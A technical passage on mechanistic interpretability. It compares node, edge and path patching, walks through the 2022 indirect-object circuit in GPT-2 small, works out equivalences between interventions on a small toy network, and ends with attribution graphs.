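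Using this decomposition, Chen and colleagues split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components and looked for the paths behind three skills: using the previous token, induction, and learning from examples in the prompt. They ran ACDC to find a circuit for every ten text samples, then repeated this on two altered versions of each text. For example, the model continues the induction prompt "Generate a question with a" with "question". One altered version ends in "the", so nothing repeats, and the other contains only the final "a". They counted a path as evidence for the skill if it appeared in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuit for either altered version, and they kept the paths that passed this test in a large enough share of samples.

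To check the result, Chen and colleagues removed each skill's paths and counted how often the model still gave its original answer. It did so 18 to 30 percent of the time after they removed 500 random paths from the circuits, but only 0 to 8 percent of the time after they removed a skill's 325 to 622 paths. The skill paths clearly matter more than random ones, but they were selected because they appear in many circuits, so a fairer comparison would use other paths that appear just as often. The test also hardly distinguishes the skills. For example, removing the induction paths left no correct answers on the previous-token samples. Chen and colleagues believe that the more complex skills contain the simpler ones, which could explain this, but so could general damage to the model.

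An earlier version, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reports the same removal figures to two decimal places but describes a different way to find the circuits. It sets edges to zero and checks whether the model's top prediction stays the same, so it is unclear which of the two procedures produced the figures.

Their main evidence that complex skills contain simpler ones is the overlap between paths. They define overlap as the share of induction's edges that also belong to the simpler previous-token skill. This share is only 19 percent with ACDC circuits but 74 percent with skill paths. Showing that induction contains the previous-token skill would require the opposite figure, the share of the previous-token skill's edges that also belong to induction.

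They also report that simpler skills use earlier layers. The previous-token skill lies mostly in layers 0 to 2 and induction in layers 0 to 6, while learning from examples involves almost the whole model. However, for both of the simpler skills, the components that receive the most paths include two in the last layer. The pattern was clear with three of the five circuit-finding methods they tried, including ACDC, but less clear with Edge Pruning and edge attribution patching.

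## The path patching of the 2022 IOI paper, and how the names came to be confused

Wang and colleagues coined the name "path patching" for a procedure that measures how one attention head, the sender, affects a receiver. The receiver is either an input of one or more later heads (their queries, keys or values) or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. A change in the sender's output can reach the receiver directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads. We can call this procedure IOI-style path patching, after the indirect object identification task, to distinguish it from the general method of the previous section.

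### The four runs

The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Do the same for the clean prompt.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output. Let the model recompute the MLPs. Store the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, with the sender back at its clean output and the receivers set to the values from step 3. Let the model recompute everything after them, and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

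Wang and colleagues say the other heads in step 3 are frozen, meaning that each gives the output it would have given without the change to the sender, even though its input is now different. If the receiver is the query of a later head, the model still computes the new query so that the researcher can store it, but the head's output stays clean. The sender's change therefore can't pass through one head to reach another.

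A receiver can be a group of inputs, such as the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0. Step 4 sets both queries to their stored values at once. This changes the output of head 9.9, which would normally alter the query of head 10.0 in the next layer, but the stored value overrides that change. The result therefore leaves out the effect of one input in the group on another.

The activations stored from the first two runs work for every sender, so each further sender needs only two more runs, or one if the receiver is the final state of the stream, because step 3 already ends with the patched logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

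### Why MLPs count as part of the connection

Wang and colleagues count an effect as direct if no other head mediates it. They concentrated on heads because only heads move information between token positions, which the task requires. An MLP may transform the sender's signal but does not move it to another position. With the other heads frozen, the signal stays at the sender's position until the receiver reads it. Each connection in the resulting circuit is therefore one step in the movement of information through the sentence, even if MLPs transform that information along the way.

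The MLPs still matter. When Wang and colleagues knocked them out one at a time, only the first had a large effect, reversing the sign of the logit difference. But knocking out all the later ones together also made the model fail, lowering the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. IOI-style path patching includes the MLPs' contribution in the effect of each connection but doesn't show it separately. A single connection can also combine many routes. Eight MLPs lie between a head in layer 0 and a head in layer 8, and the signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives 2⁸ = 256 routes.

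### The procedure on the toy network

In the toy network, f0 and f2 are heads and f1 is an MLP. To measure the effect of f0 on the output, we set f0 to its corrupted value of 4 and freeze f2 at 24. The MLP reads 1 + 4 = 5 and adds 25, so the output is 1 + 4 + 25 + 24 = 54, or 18 more than in the clean run.

To measure the effect of f0 on f2, we make the same changes but store the input that f2 would receive, 1 + 4 + 25 = 30. In the last run, f0 and f1 output 2 and 9 again, while f2 receives 30 and adds 60. The output is 1 + 2 + 9 + 60 = 72, which is 36 more than in the clean run.

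The table lists the four paths through f0 and shows which of them each intervention changes.

| Path | Node f0 | f0 to Y, IOI-style | Edge f0→Y | f0 to f2, IOI-style | Edge f0→f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x→f0→Y | +2 | +2 | +2 | | |
| x→f0→f1→Y | +16 | +16 | | | |
| x→f0→f2→Y | +4 | | | +4 | +4 |
| x→f0→f1→f2→Y | +32 | | | +32 | |
| Total | **+54** | **+18** | **+2** | **+36** | **+4** |

The IOI-style effect of f0 on the output is 16 larger than the edge effect because it includes the route through the MLP. It is 36 smaller than the node effect because the frozen head f2 blocks the other two paths. From f0 to f2, the route through the MLP accounts for 32 of the 36, so most of the "direct" effect of one head on the other here passes through the MLP between them.

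The two IOI-style effects add up to the node effect because every path from f0 either goes through f2 or avoids it, and the output is the sum of the two parts. They generally would not in a real model, where many non-linear components follow.

The shortcut for edge patching, which adds the change in the sender's output to the receiver's input, doesn't work here. f0's output changes by 2, but f2's input changes by 18, from 12 to 30, because f1's output also changes in response. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives this as the reason the 2022 procedure is not edge patching.

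Recomputing the MLPs also limits what the method can distinguish. In the variant of the toy network, only f1 reads f0, and it passes on a copy of f0's output. Node patching f0 gave 90 in both networks, and IOI-style path patching doesn't distinguish them either. In the variant, f1 adds 25 + 4 = 29, so patching from f0 to the output gives 1 + 29 + 24 = 54, and patching from f0 to f2 gives 72, the same results as in the original. Edge patching reveals the difference, because the variant has no edges f0→Y or f0→f2. So the 2022 procedure can show that a head influences the output without going through another head, but not that it writes to the output directly.

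### Tracing the circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues used the procedure to find their circuit for indirect object identification, working back from the logits toward the input. They patched from each head to the current receiver, picked out the heads with large effects, and studied what those heads do. The inputs to those heads then became the next receivers. The table shows the main steps for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

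| Receiver | Position of the sender | Heads found | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state of the stream | final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | name movers |
| Final state of the stream | final "to" | 10.7, 11.10 | negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | duplicate token heads |
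| Values of the S-inhibition heads | second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 | previous-token heads |

In the first step, patching any of the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching either negative name mover raised it. The name movers attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads copy whatever they attend to by applying each head's value and output matrices to the residual stream at a name's position and converting the result to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

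They also found that the more a name mover attends to a name, the more its output points in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This check measures what the head writes to the logits without any MLP in between, so it gives evidence that path patching alone could not. It doesn't show how much of the patching effect comes from this direct route.

Wang and colleagues next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". They set aside the values, because these heads seemed simply to copy names, and the keys at "Mary", because that word comes too early in the sentence for the residual stream there to contain much information about the task. That left the queries at the final "to". Four heads had a large effect through these queries, and patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These four are the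 S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues looked for heads that write useful information at that position. They found four heads, two that attend to the first "John" and two induction heads that attend to the next word, "went". They then found the two previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on by patching into the induction heads' keys at "went".

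When the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values were patched separately, no head had a significant direct effect on the queries. Patching the keys identified three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, with less clear attention patterns. The two duplicate token heads' effect through the keys appeared to be the opposite of their effect through the values. A node patch would have combined the two effects into one number.

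The heads found this way number 18, and the eight backup name movers bring the circuit to 26.

### What the path patching steps left open

Path patching showed which heads influence the name movers' attention, but not what information those heads send. The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from the name "John" or away from the position where it first occurs. To separate the two possibilities, Wang and colleagues used ordinary node patching. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from altered sentences in which the repeated name, its first position, or both had changed.

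| Information about the name | Position unchanged | Position swapped with the other name |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| from a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| swapped with the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The entries are logit differences. Swapping the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while swapping the name signal alone only halves the logit difference. A simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

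logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is unchanged and −1 if it is swapped, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much.

Wang and colleagues explain that they used node patching here because the later name movers, backup heads and negative heads depend on earlier members of their own groups, and path patching ignores these interactions. To measure the full effect of a false signal, they had to let the model recompute all these heads. They therefore discovered the circuit using both interventions, path patching to find connections and node patching to find out what those connections carry.

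### Later uses of the same procedure

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated this backward search on a larger model, GPT-2 medium, and found much the same indirect object circuit. They then traced the circuit for a task in which the model reads a list of colored objects and has to name the color of one of them. Many of the same heads copied the answer to the output, but patching into their queries led mainly to heads that indicate which object the question is about, rather than what to avoid.

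When Merullo and colleagues kept only the top 2 percent of heads for each circuit, 25 of 32 (78 percent) belonged to both. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify such an overlap.

At each step of a manual search, the researcher has to decide which effects are large enough to follow. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, use an automatic rule. If *x* is a sender's effect on the current receiver, the search keeps the sender when

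|x| − |mean effect| > K′ · standard deviation,  with K′ = K + 2/√(l·H)

Here *K* is a constant that the researcher chooses, *l* is the sender's layer and *H* is the number of heads per layer. Effects from early layers are noisier, so the extra term makes the test stricter for them. In GPT-2 small, it adds 0.58 to *K* in layer 1 and 0.17 in layer 11. If no effect exceeds a fixed minimum, the search keeps no sender for that receiver.

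For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, this search selected 21 heads that restored 97 percent of the original logit difference. A manual search had selected 15 heads that restored 76 percent, and 14 of them were also among the 21. But the automatic result depends strongly on the thresholds. Across the 16 settings that Andersen and colleagues tried, the circuit for this task ranged from 13 to 115 heads. They chose among these circuits by size and performance, so the final choice still required judgment even though the individual steps did not.

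The search is slow on large models because every head it keeps becomes a receiver with its own list of possible senders. Accelerated Path Patching (APP) first removes heads that are unlikely to matter. It scores each head by its weights and by how much its activations differ between the clean and corrupted prompts. This score alone would discard some necessary heads, such as previous-token heads, which behave similarly on both prompts. Andersen and colleagues therefore keep any head that passes either this test or an ordinary pruning test on the clean prompts alone.

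This step removes 56 percent of the heads on average and reduces the computation for the whole search by 60 to 93 percent. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the faster search recovered 18 of the 21 heads and added one that was not among them. It was much less accurate in GPT-2 large, where it found only 92 of the 193 heads that the full search had selected, and the share of the logit difference that the circuit restored fell from 93 to 68 percent.

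### How the names diverged

An arrow from a sender to a receiver represents a connection in the 2022 paper and an edge in the factorized view. But the paper's arrow includes every route through the MLPs in between, while an edge includes none of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the name "path patching" when they generalised the method in 2023. In their terms, an IOI-style experiment corrupts every path that goes through the sender, reaches the receiver with nothing but MLPs in between, and then takes any route to the output.

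*How To Do Patching Fast* introduced the name "edge patching" in 2024 to distinguish changing a single connection from node patching and path patching. It states that no earlier work had explicitly named this intervention. ACDC had been patching edges since 2023, however, and edge attribution patching already had "edge" in its name.

Many descriptions don't follow this distinction. Heimersheim and Nanda define path patching as a patch that affects only one target component, and call the connection between two components a path. Taken literally, this is edge patching, because recomputing an MLP on the way would affect a second component. In their example, a hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words. The "paths" they patch, such as the one from "Peace" to the neuron, are single connections,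 which fits this reading.

Merullo and colleagues describe two procedures in one appendix. The first, their general recipe, is edge patching, because it freezes every component after the sender except the receiver. The second, which they actually used, follows Wang and colleagues in letting the model recompute the MLPs. On the toy network, the general recipe would give an effect of +2 from f0 to the output, and the procedure they used would give +18.

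Andersen and colleagues also use "path patching" for two different methods. In their review of earlier work, they describe it as replacing the activations of individual components in a clean run, and cite Vig and colleagues' 2020 study of gender bias as an example. That description fits node patching, which is also the method Vig and colleagues used. In their own experiments, however, Andersen and colleagues use the 2022 procedure with heads as senders and receivers.

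Papers also differ in what they use the method for. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) select nodes first and then edges, and they call the edge-selection stage "iterative path patching". Andersen and colleagues contrast edge-level methods with their own search for components. Both uses are understandable, because each test in the 2022 procedure measures a connection but researchers often report the result as a list of heads.

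The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes path patching as an intervention on one specific path that leaves the rest of the network untouched, and gives the 2022 circuit as an example. But the 2022 procedure changes many paths at once, since it includes all routes through the MLPs before the receiver and all routes after it.

The table translates these uses of the terms.

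| Work | Term | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | path patching | IOI-style path patching |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | path patching | corrupted input to chosen paths in the treeified view |
| Merullo and colleagues, general recipe | path patching | edge patching |
| Merullo and colleagues, experiments | path patching | IOI-style path patching |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | path patching | edge patching, if taken literally |
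| *How To Do Patching Fast* | edge patching | edge patching |
| Andersen and colleagues, review of earlier work | path patching | node patching |
| Andersen and colleagues, experiments | path patching | IOI-style path patching |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | path patching | one path in the treeified view |

### Taking the factorized view for the treeified view

The drawings can cause a similar confusion between patching a path and patching its edges, because the factorized view shows the path x→f0→f1→Y as three connected arrows. Patching those three edges does not patch the path, since each component in that view still computes only one output for everything that reads from it.

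Suppose we give the edges x→f0, f0→f1 and f1→Y their corrupted values. The head f0 reads 2 and outputs 4, and f1 reads 1 + 4 = 5 and outputs 25. Then f2 reads 1 + 4 + 25 = 30 and adds 60, although it isn't on the path. The output receives f1's stored corrupted value, 36, so the total is 1 + 4 + 36 + 60 = 101. This is 65 more than in the clean run, while patching the path itself adds only 16.

Two things have gone wrong. The changed outputs of f0 and f1 have reached components outside the path, and the stored value of 36 comes from a run that corrupted both of f1's inputs, not just the one on the path. Patching only f0→f1 avoids the second problem but not the first, and gives +48.

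### Identifying an experiment by three questions

The name alone doesn't settle which intervention a paper used, so a reader has to check the procedure. The reader can tell the four interventions apart by what the researcher freezes, what the model recomputes, and what receives the change.

| Intervention | What stays frozen? | What does the model recompute? | Who receives the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
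| Node patching | nothing | everything after the node | every later reader |
| Edge patching | every component between sender and receiver | the receiver and everything after it | one reader |
| IOI-style path patching | the other heads between sender and receiver | the MLPs between them, then everything after the receiver | the chosen inputs of later heads, or the final state of the stream |
| Path patching | every copy of a component off the chosen paths | the copies on those paths | the next component on each path |

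An edge patching library may not freeze anything explicitly, because it adds the change only to the receiver's input.

Published definitions often specify the receiver but not what happens to the MLPs. For experiments that patch from one head to another, the code usually shows which method was used. The experiment is IOI-style path patching if the run with the corrupted sender holds only the other heads at their stored values, and edge patching if it also holds the MLPs at theirs.

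## When two interventions give the same result

Interventions that look different in code can give the same output. Knowing when they do lets a researcher replace a slow procedure with a faster one, or compare results from papers that used different procedures. We call two interventions equivalent only if they give the same output for every network and every pair of inputs. In the toy network, patching x→f2 and patching f0→Y both give 38, but only by coincidence. If f0 tripled its input, the first patch would raise the output by 2 and the second by 3.

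### A node and all its outgoing edges

Patching a node gives the same result as patching all its outgoing edges at once with the same value. A node affects later components only through the output they receive from it, and both interventions replace that output with the same value. The first component to receive it therefore computes the same output in both cases, and so does every component after that. With edge patching, the node still computes its own output, but no later component receives it.

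If we send 4 along f0→f1, f0→f2 and f0→Y, then f1, f2 and Y each receive the same input as when we patched f0 as a node, and the output is again 90. If we leave out f0→Y, the output is 88. In a real model, the full set of edges includes those into the query, key and value of every later head.

The replacement can be any value, including zero or a mean, as long as every edge carries the same one. If a node has only one reader, patching its outgoing edge is the same as patching the node. In the toy network, f2 has only one reader, and both interventions give 96. In GPT-2 small, only the last MLP has a single reader, because the heads in the last layer feed that MLP as well as the output.

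### An edge and all the paths that contain it

Patching an edge with the sender's stored corrupted value gives the same result as corrupting every path that contains the edge. For example, the corrupted value of f1 is 36, so patching the edge f1→Y gives 1 + 2 + 36 + 24 = 63. Two paths contain this edge, x→f1→Y and x→f0→f1→Y. If we set their copies of the input, x₃ and x₄, to 2, the copy of f1 that feeds Y receives 2 + 4 = 6 and outputs 36. The other copy of f1 still outputs 9, so the final output is again 63.

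The general proof uses the treeified view, in which each copy of the receiver has its own copy of the sender below it. Corrupting every path that contains the edge corrupts all the inputs below these copies of the sender and no others. Each copy of the sender then outputs the sender's stored corrupted value, and everything else the receiver reads stays clean. Every copy of the receiver therefore reads exactly what the receiver reads under edge patching, and the rest of the computation is the same.

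The argument also works for a set of edges. Patching them together corrupts every path that contains at least one of them. This is why ACDC and path patching both gave 86 earlier. ACDC corrupted every edge outside the chain x→f0→f1→f2→Y, which corrupted every path except that chain. Path patching corrupted the same paths.

The number of paths that contain an edge is the number of routes from the input to the sender times the number of routes from the receiver to the output. In the toy network, x→Y, f0→Y, x→f2 and f0→f2 each lie on only one path, so patching any of them patches a single path. In GPT-2 small, an edge from a head in layer 5 to a head in layer 9 lies on 26⁵ × 2 × 26² paths, or about 16 billion.

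This equivalence holds only if the sender's patched value comes from a fully corrupted run. Zeros and means don't generally meet this condition, because there may be no input on which the sender and everything before it would produce them.

### IOI-style path patching and edge patching

IOI-style path patching differs from edge patching only in that it recomputes the MLPs between the sender and the receiver. The two therefore give the same result for a single receiver if there are no such MLPs, or if the researcher freezes them along with the heads. In both cases, the sender's output is the only term that changes in the sum that makes up the receiver's input.

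In the toy network, no MLP lies between f2 and the output, and both methods give 96. The MLP f1 lies between f0 and the output. If we freeze f1 at 9, IOI-style patching from f0 to the output gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 24 = 38 instead of 54, and patching from f0 to f2 gives 40 instead of 72. Both new results match edge patching.

In GPT-2, there is always an MLP between heads in different layers, because each layer's MLP runs after its heads. The methods therefore agree for every pair of heads only in attention-only models, such as the one in the induction experiment. Some models, including Pythia, run each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so there is no MLP between heads in adjacent layers.

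With several receivers, freezing the MLPs is not enough to make the two interventions equivalent, because the procedure of Wang and colleagues leaves out the effect of one receiver on another. Suppose we freeze f1 and choose both f2 and the output as receivers for f0. The stored value for the output is computed with f2 frozen, so the result is 38. If we instead patch the edges f0→f2 and f0→Y together, f2 adds 28 and the output is 1 + 4 + 9 + 28 = 42. The interventions are equivalent for several receivers only if no receiver can affect another.

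Miller and colleagues describe the 2022 procedure as equivalent to edge patching, while *How To Do Patching Fast* states that it is not edge patching. Both statements can be correct because they use different graphs. Miller and colleagues take only the heads as nodes and count the MLPs as part of the connections. In that graph, f2 reads a function of *x* and f0:

x + f0 + (x + f0)²

Replacing f0 with 4 in this expression gives 30, which is what f2 receives in the 2022 procedure. If MLPs are also nodes, the same experiment patches several edges.

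### Removing the nodes outside a circuit

Researchers often test a circuit by replacing the output of every node outside it. By the first equivalence, this is the same as patching all the outgoing edges of those nodes. Their incoming edges make no difference, because the replacement overwrites their outputs. This test therefore keeps every edge between the remaining nodes, even those the researcher doesn't think the circuit uses.

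Suppose a researcher claims that the toy network works through the chain x→f0→f1→f2→Y. All three components belong to this circuit, so a node test replaces nothing and the output stays at 36, a perfect result. The node test therefore can't distinguish the chain from the full network. An edge test corrupts the other six edges and changes the output to 86.

The indirect object circuit has 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues also leave all 12 MLPs in place. Together with the input and the output, that makes 40 nodes and 780 pairs of nodes. Heads in the same layer can't be connected, which rules out 30 pairs, so a node test keeps 750 edges even if we ignore token positions and count one input per head. Wang and colleagues did not trace most of these edges. This is one reason the same circuit can score differently in the node and edge tests that Miller and colleagues compare.

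### Isolating one path with edges

An edge usually lies on several paths, but a combination of edge patches can still isolate one of them. To corrupt only x→f0→f1→Y, we send the corrupted value 4 along f0→f1, so that f1 reads 5 and outputs 25. Only the output should receive this 25, so we hold f1→f2 at its stored clean value of 9. Then f2 still adds 24, and the output is 1 + 2 + 25 + 24 = 52, the same result as with path patching.

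*How To Do Patching Fast* describes a general version that starts from the other direction. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and restores the clean value on every edge outside the path. For x→f0→f1→Y, that means seven of the ten edges:

| Reader | Restored clean values | Live values | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | | x: 2 | 2 |
| f1 | x: 1 | f0: 4 | 5 |
| f2 | x: 1, f0: 2, f1: 9 | | 12 |
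| Y | x: 1, f0: 2, f2: 24 | f1: 25 | 52 |

The second equivalence, with clean and corrupted swapped, explains why this works. Restoring a set of edges makes every path that contains one of them clean, so only paths made up entirely of unrestored edges stay corrupted. The edges of a single path form a chain with no other route from the input to the output, so restoring every other edge leaves only that path corrupted. Edge patching can therefore isolate any single path in one patched run, without building the tree.

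Edge patching can also handle many groups of paths. One run is enough to test a hypothesis defined by a list of important edges, where a path is important when all its edges are on the list. *How To Do Patching Fast* notes that this covers any causal scrubbing hypothesis that only sorts edges into important and unimportant ones and uses one pair of prompts.

### Two paths that edges can't separate

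The method can fail when a hypothesis lists paths instead of edges. *How To Do Patching Fast* gives an example from the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, in a model with an MLP between two layers of attention heads. One path runs through head 0.0, the MLP and head 1.0, and the other through head 0.1, the MLP and head 1.1. To patch both paths, head 1.0 must receive an MLP output that reflects only the change in head 0.0, and head 1.1 must receive one that reflects only the change in head 0.1.

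In the toy network, we can try to corrupt x→f0→f1→Y and x→f1→f2→Y together. The copy of f1 that feeds the output reads a clean 1 from *x* and a corrupted 4 from f0, so it outputs 5² = 25. The copy that feeds f2 reads a corrupted 2 from *x* and a clean 2 from f0, so it outputs 4² = 16. Path patching therefore gives

1 + 2 + 25 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 16) = 66

An edge-patched run can use only three values of f1: the stored clean value 9, the stored corrupted value 36, and the value f1 computes during the run. The computed value can be 25 or 16, but not both. If we use the general method and leave the edges of both paths unrestored, f1 receives both corrupted inputs and sends 36 to both readers. The output is then 117 instead of 66, because the unrestored edges also form the paths x→f1→Y and x→f0→f1→f2→Y.

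A second run solves the problem. In the first run, we corrupt only x→f1 and store f1's output, 16. In the second, we corrupt f0→f1, let f1's new output of 25 reach the model's output, and patch the stored 16 into f1→f2. This gives 66, but it requires computing f1 on two different partly corrupted inputs.

### At most one live value per node

We can turn this example into a general condition. The derivation here is our own, not a published result.

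Choose a set of paths to corrupt, and look at one component's copies in the tree. Each copy falls into one of three cases:

- None of the routes into it are corrupted, so it outputs the stored clean value.
- All of the routes into it are corrupted, so it outputs the stored corrupted value.
- Only some are corrupted, so its output must be computed during the patched run.

A run computes each component only once, so edge patching can reproduce path patching's result in one run if, for each component, all partly corrupted copies have the same routes corrupted.

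We can show that this is enough by going through the components in order. The input to a partly corrupted copy is a sum with one term per sender, and each term is the sender's clean value, its corrupted value or its single live value. We can set each edge to carry the matching value. Because the earlier live values are already correct, the component then computes its own live value correctly. The output is the last component, so it is correct too.

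If two copies have different routes corrupted, one run is not enough in general, though it may be in a particular network. If the corrupted input in our example is −1 instead of 2, the copies receive −1 and 1. Both output 1, so the same live value works for both.

*How To Do Patching Fast* words the condition differently, stating that edge patching can implement any treeified hypothesis "in which all instances of a node have the same input". That is sufficient, but taken literally it is stricter than necessary. When we isolated x→f0→f1→Y, one copy of f1 had input 5 and the other had input 3, yet edge patching worked because the second copy's output was already stored. The post's example of isolating a path also breaks the literal condition, since only one of the heads that read the MLP's output should receive the changed version. The author may have meant the condition to apply only to the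 copies that the run has to compute.

The condition also shows when the 2022 procedure needs its extra run. Measuring the effect of f0 on f2 requires f1 to send 25 to f2 and 9 to the output. Only the 25 is a live value, so a single run is enough. In that run, we corrupt f0→f1 and f0→f2 and hold f0→Y and f1→Y clean, which gives 72. But when the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0, the MLP in layer 9 can need two live values. It must send head 10.0 an output computed with the sender changed and head 9.9 frozen, and send later components an output computed with head 9.9 changed and the sender clean.

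### How many sets of paths each method can corrupt

The toy network has eight paths, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of paths to corrupt. The table shows how many of these sets each method can corrupt in one patched run.

| Method | Sets of paths |
|---|---|
| Corrupt any of the nodes f0, f1 and f2 in a clean run | 8 |
| Corrupt any edges in a clean run | 160 |
| Restore any edges in a corrupted run | 160 |
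| Set each edge to its clean, corrupted or live value | 224 |
| Path patching | 256 |

Only f1 limits which sets of paths the edge methods can corrupt, because it is the only component with more than one route in and more than one route out. In a clean run with some edges corrupted, if x→f0→f1→Y and x→f1→f2→Y both stay clean, then so do x→f0→f1→f2→Y and x→f1→Y. With three settings per edge, the only sets that cannot be produced are those with one route into f1 corrupted for f2 and the other corrupted for Y. This rules out 2 of the 16 ways to corrupt the four paths through f1. The other four paths can be clean or corrupted independently, so 32 of the 256 sets cannot be produced.

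The share grows quickly with depth. If one more component followed f2, f2 would have four routes in and two readers. Of the 256 ways to choose which routes to corrupt for each reader, 14 × 13 = 182, or 71 percent, would require two live values. But researchers don't choose paths at random, and a hypothesis about a few connected edges may well satisfy the condition even in a deep model.

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines a similar hierarchy of node, edge and path interventions, in which each kind is a special case of the next. An edge intervention gives one cause different values for different direct consequences. In the paper's example, if smoking damages the heart only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes remove smoking's effect on the heart but leave its other effects in place.

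However, they study which effects an analyst can calculate from population data, not which effects a programmer can produce in one run. They prove that under a standard causal model with independent errors, analysts can calculate the effects of edge interventions, but not those of path interventions that no edge intervention can express. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) gives a simple test for whether a path intervention's effect can be calculated: no selected path may share its first edge with an unselected one. The toy network's input has four outgoing edges, so only 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 sets of paths pass.

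Even the path x→f0→f1→Y fails this test, because three other paths also begin with x→f0, which makes f0 a recanting witness. In a network, we can store both of f0's values, so the only difficulty is when we need a second live value, and we can get it from another run.

### Adding up paths in a linear network

If every component is linear, the effects of different paths add up. We can then measure each path separately and sum the results, so no component has to hold two values at once. Researchers can make a network linear by freezing the parts that make it non-linear.

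In the toy network, f1 multiplies its input by itself. On the clean input, it multiplies 3 by 3. If we freeze the multiplier at 3, f1 becomes the linear function 3*z*. On the clean input it still outputs 9, and the network still outputs 36. Each path now contributes the product of the multipliers along it:

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| x→Y | 1 |
| x→f0→Y | 2 |
| x→f1→Y | 3 |
| x→f2→Y | 2 |
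| x→f0→f1→Y | 6 |
| x→f0→f2→Y | 4 |
| x→f1→f2→Y | 6 |
| x→f0→f1→f2→Y | 12 |
| Total | 36 |

Corrupting a path doubles its input and so doubles its contribution. The two paths in Marks's example therefore add 6 + 6 = 12, whether we corrupt them together or one at a time.

We don't need to list the paths to find their total. Let *A* be a matrix with one row per receiver and one column per sender, where each entry is the receiver's multiplier:

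| To | from x | from f0 | from f1 | from f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f0 | 2 | | | |
| f1 | 3 | 3 | | |
| f2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To make the matrix square, we add an empty row for *x* and an empty column for *Y*. Multiplying *A* by itself joins edges end to end, so *A*² contains the sum over all two-edge routes between each pair of nodes, *A*³ the sum over all three-edge routes, and so on. From *x* to *Y*, the four powers give 1, 7, 16 and 12, which add up to 36. No route has five edges, so *A*⁵ = 0 and

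A + A² + A³ + A⁴ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where *I* is the identity matrix. We can check this by multiplying *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + *A*⁴ by *I* − *A*. All the terms cancel except *I* − *A*⁵, which is *I*. One matrix inverse therefore sums the routes between every pair of nodes, however many there are.

The frozen network reproduces the clean run exactly, but it can be badly wrong about the effects of interventions. On the corrupted input it outputs 72, while the real network outputs 126, because the real multiplier rises from 3 to 6. Patching f0 raises the frozen network's output by 24 and the real one's by 54. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise argues that in real transformers, the relevance of connections can't always be split into independent scores for each edge.

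### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use linear paths to study Anthropic's language models. They train sparse features to replace the MLPs. For each prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model, and add error terms to make up for what the features miss. The resulting model therefore gives exactly the original output on that prompt. An attribution graph shows how its features, tokens and error terms contribute to one another and to the output.

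With its attention pattern frozen, a head is a linear map from earlier positions to the current one. An edge between two features therefore sums all the linear routes between them through heads and the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, an edge across five layers would include 13⁵ = 371,293 routes, before counting token positions. Ameisen and colleagues use one backward pass per target feature to compute the total from every earlier feature, without listing the routes. Their edges thus pass through attention heads and end at the features that replace MLPs, while the edges in the 2022 procedure pass through MLPs and end at heads.

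The input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If that input is above the feature's threshold, the feature passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it outputs zero. The contributions of the paths therefore add up as long as the same features stay active. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 10 receives 8 along one edge and 4 along another, so it outputs 12. Removing the second edge lowers its input to 8, which is below the threshold, so its output falls to 0 rather than 8.

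Ameisen and colleagues use the matrix inverse to decide which parts of the graph to keep, since even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and compute (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I* to get each node's influence on the output over all routes. In the toy network, the edges into f2 carry 1, 2 and 9, which become 1/12, 2/12 and 9/12. The influence on the output is 0.75 for f1 and 0.67 for each of f0 and f2. These values are also the fractions of the total of 36 that pass through each component in the frozen network. For example, the four paths through f1 contribute 27, which is 0.75 of the total.

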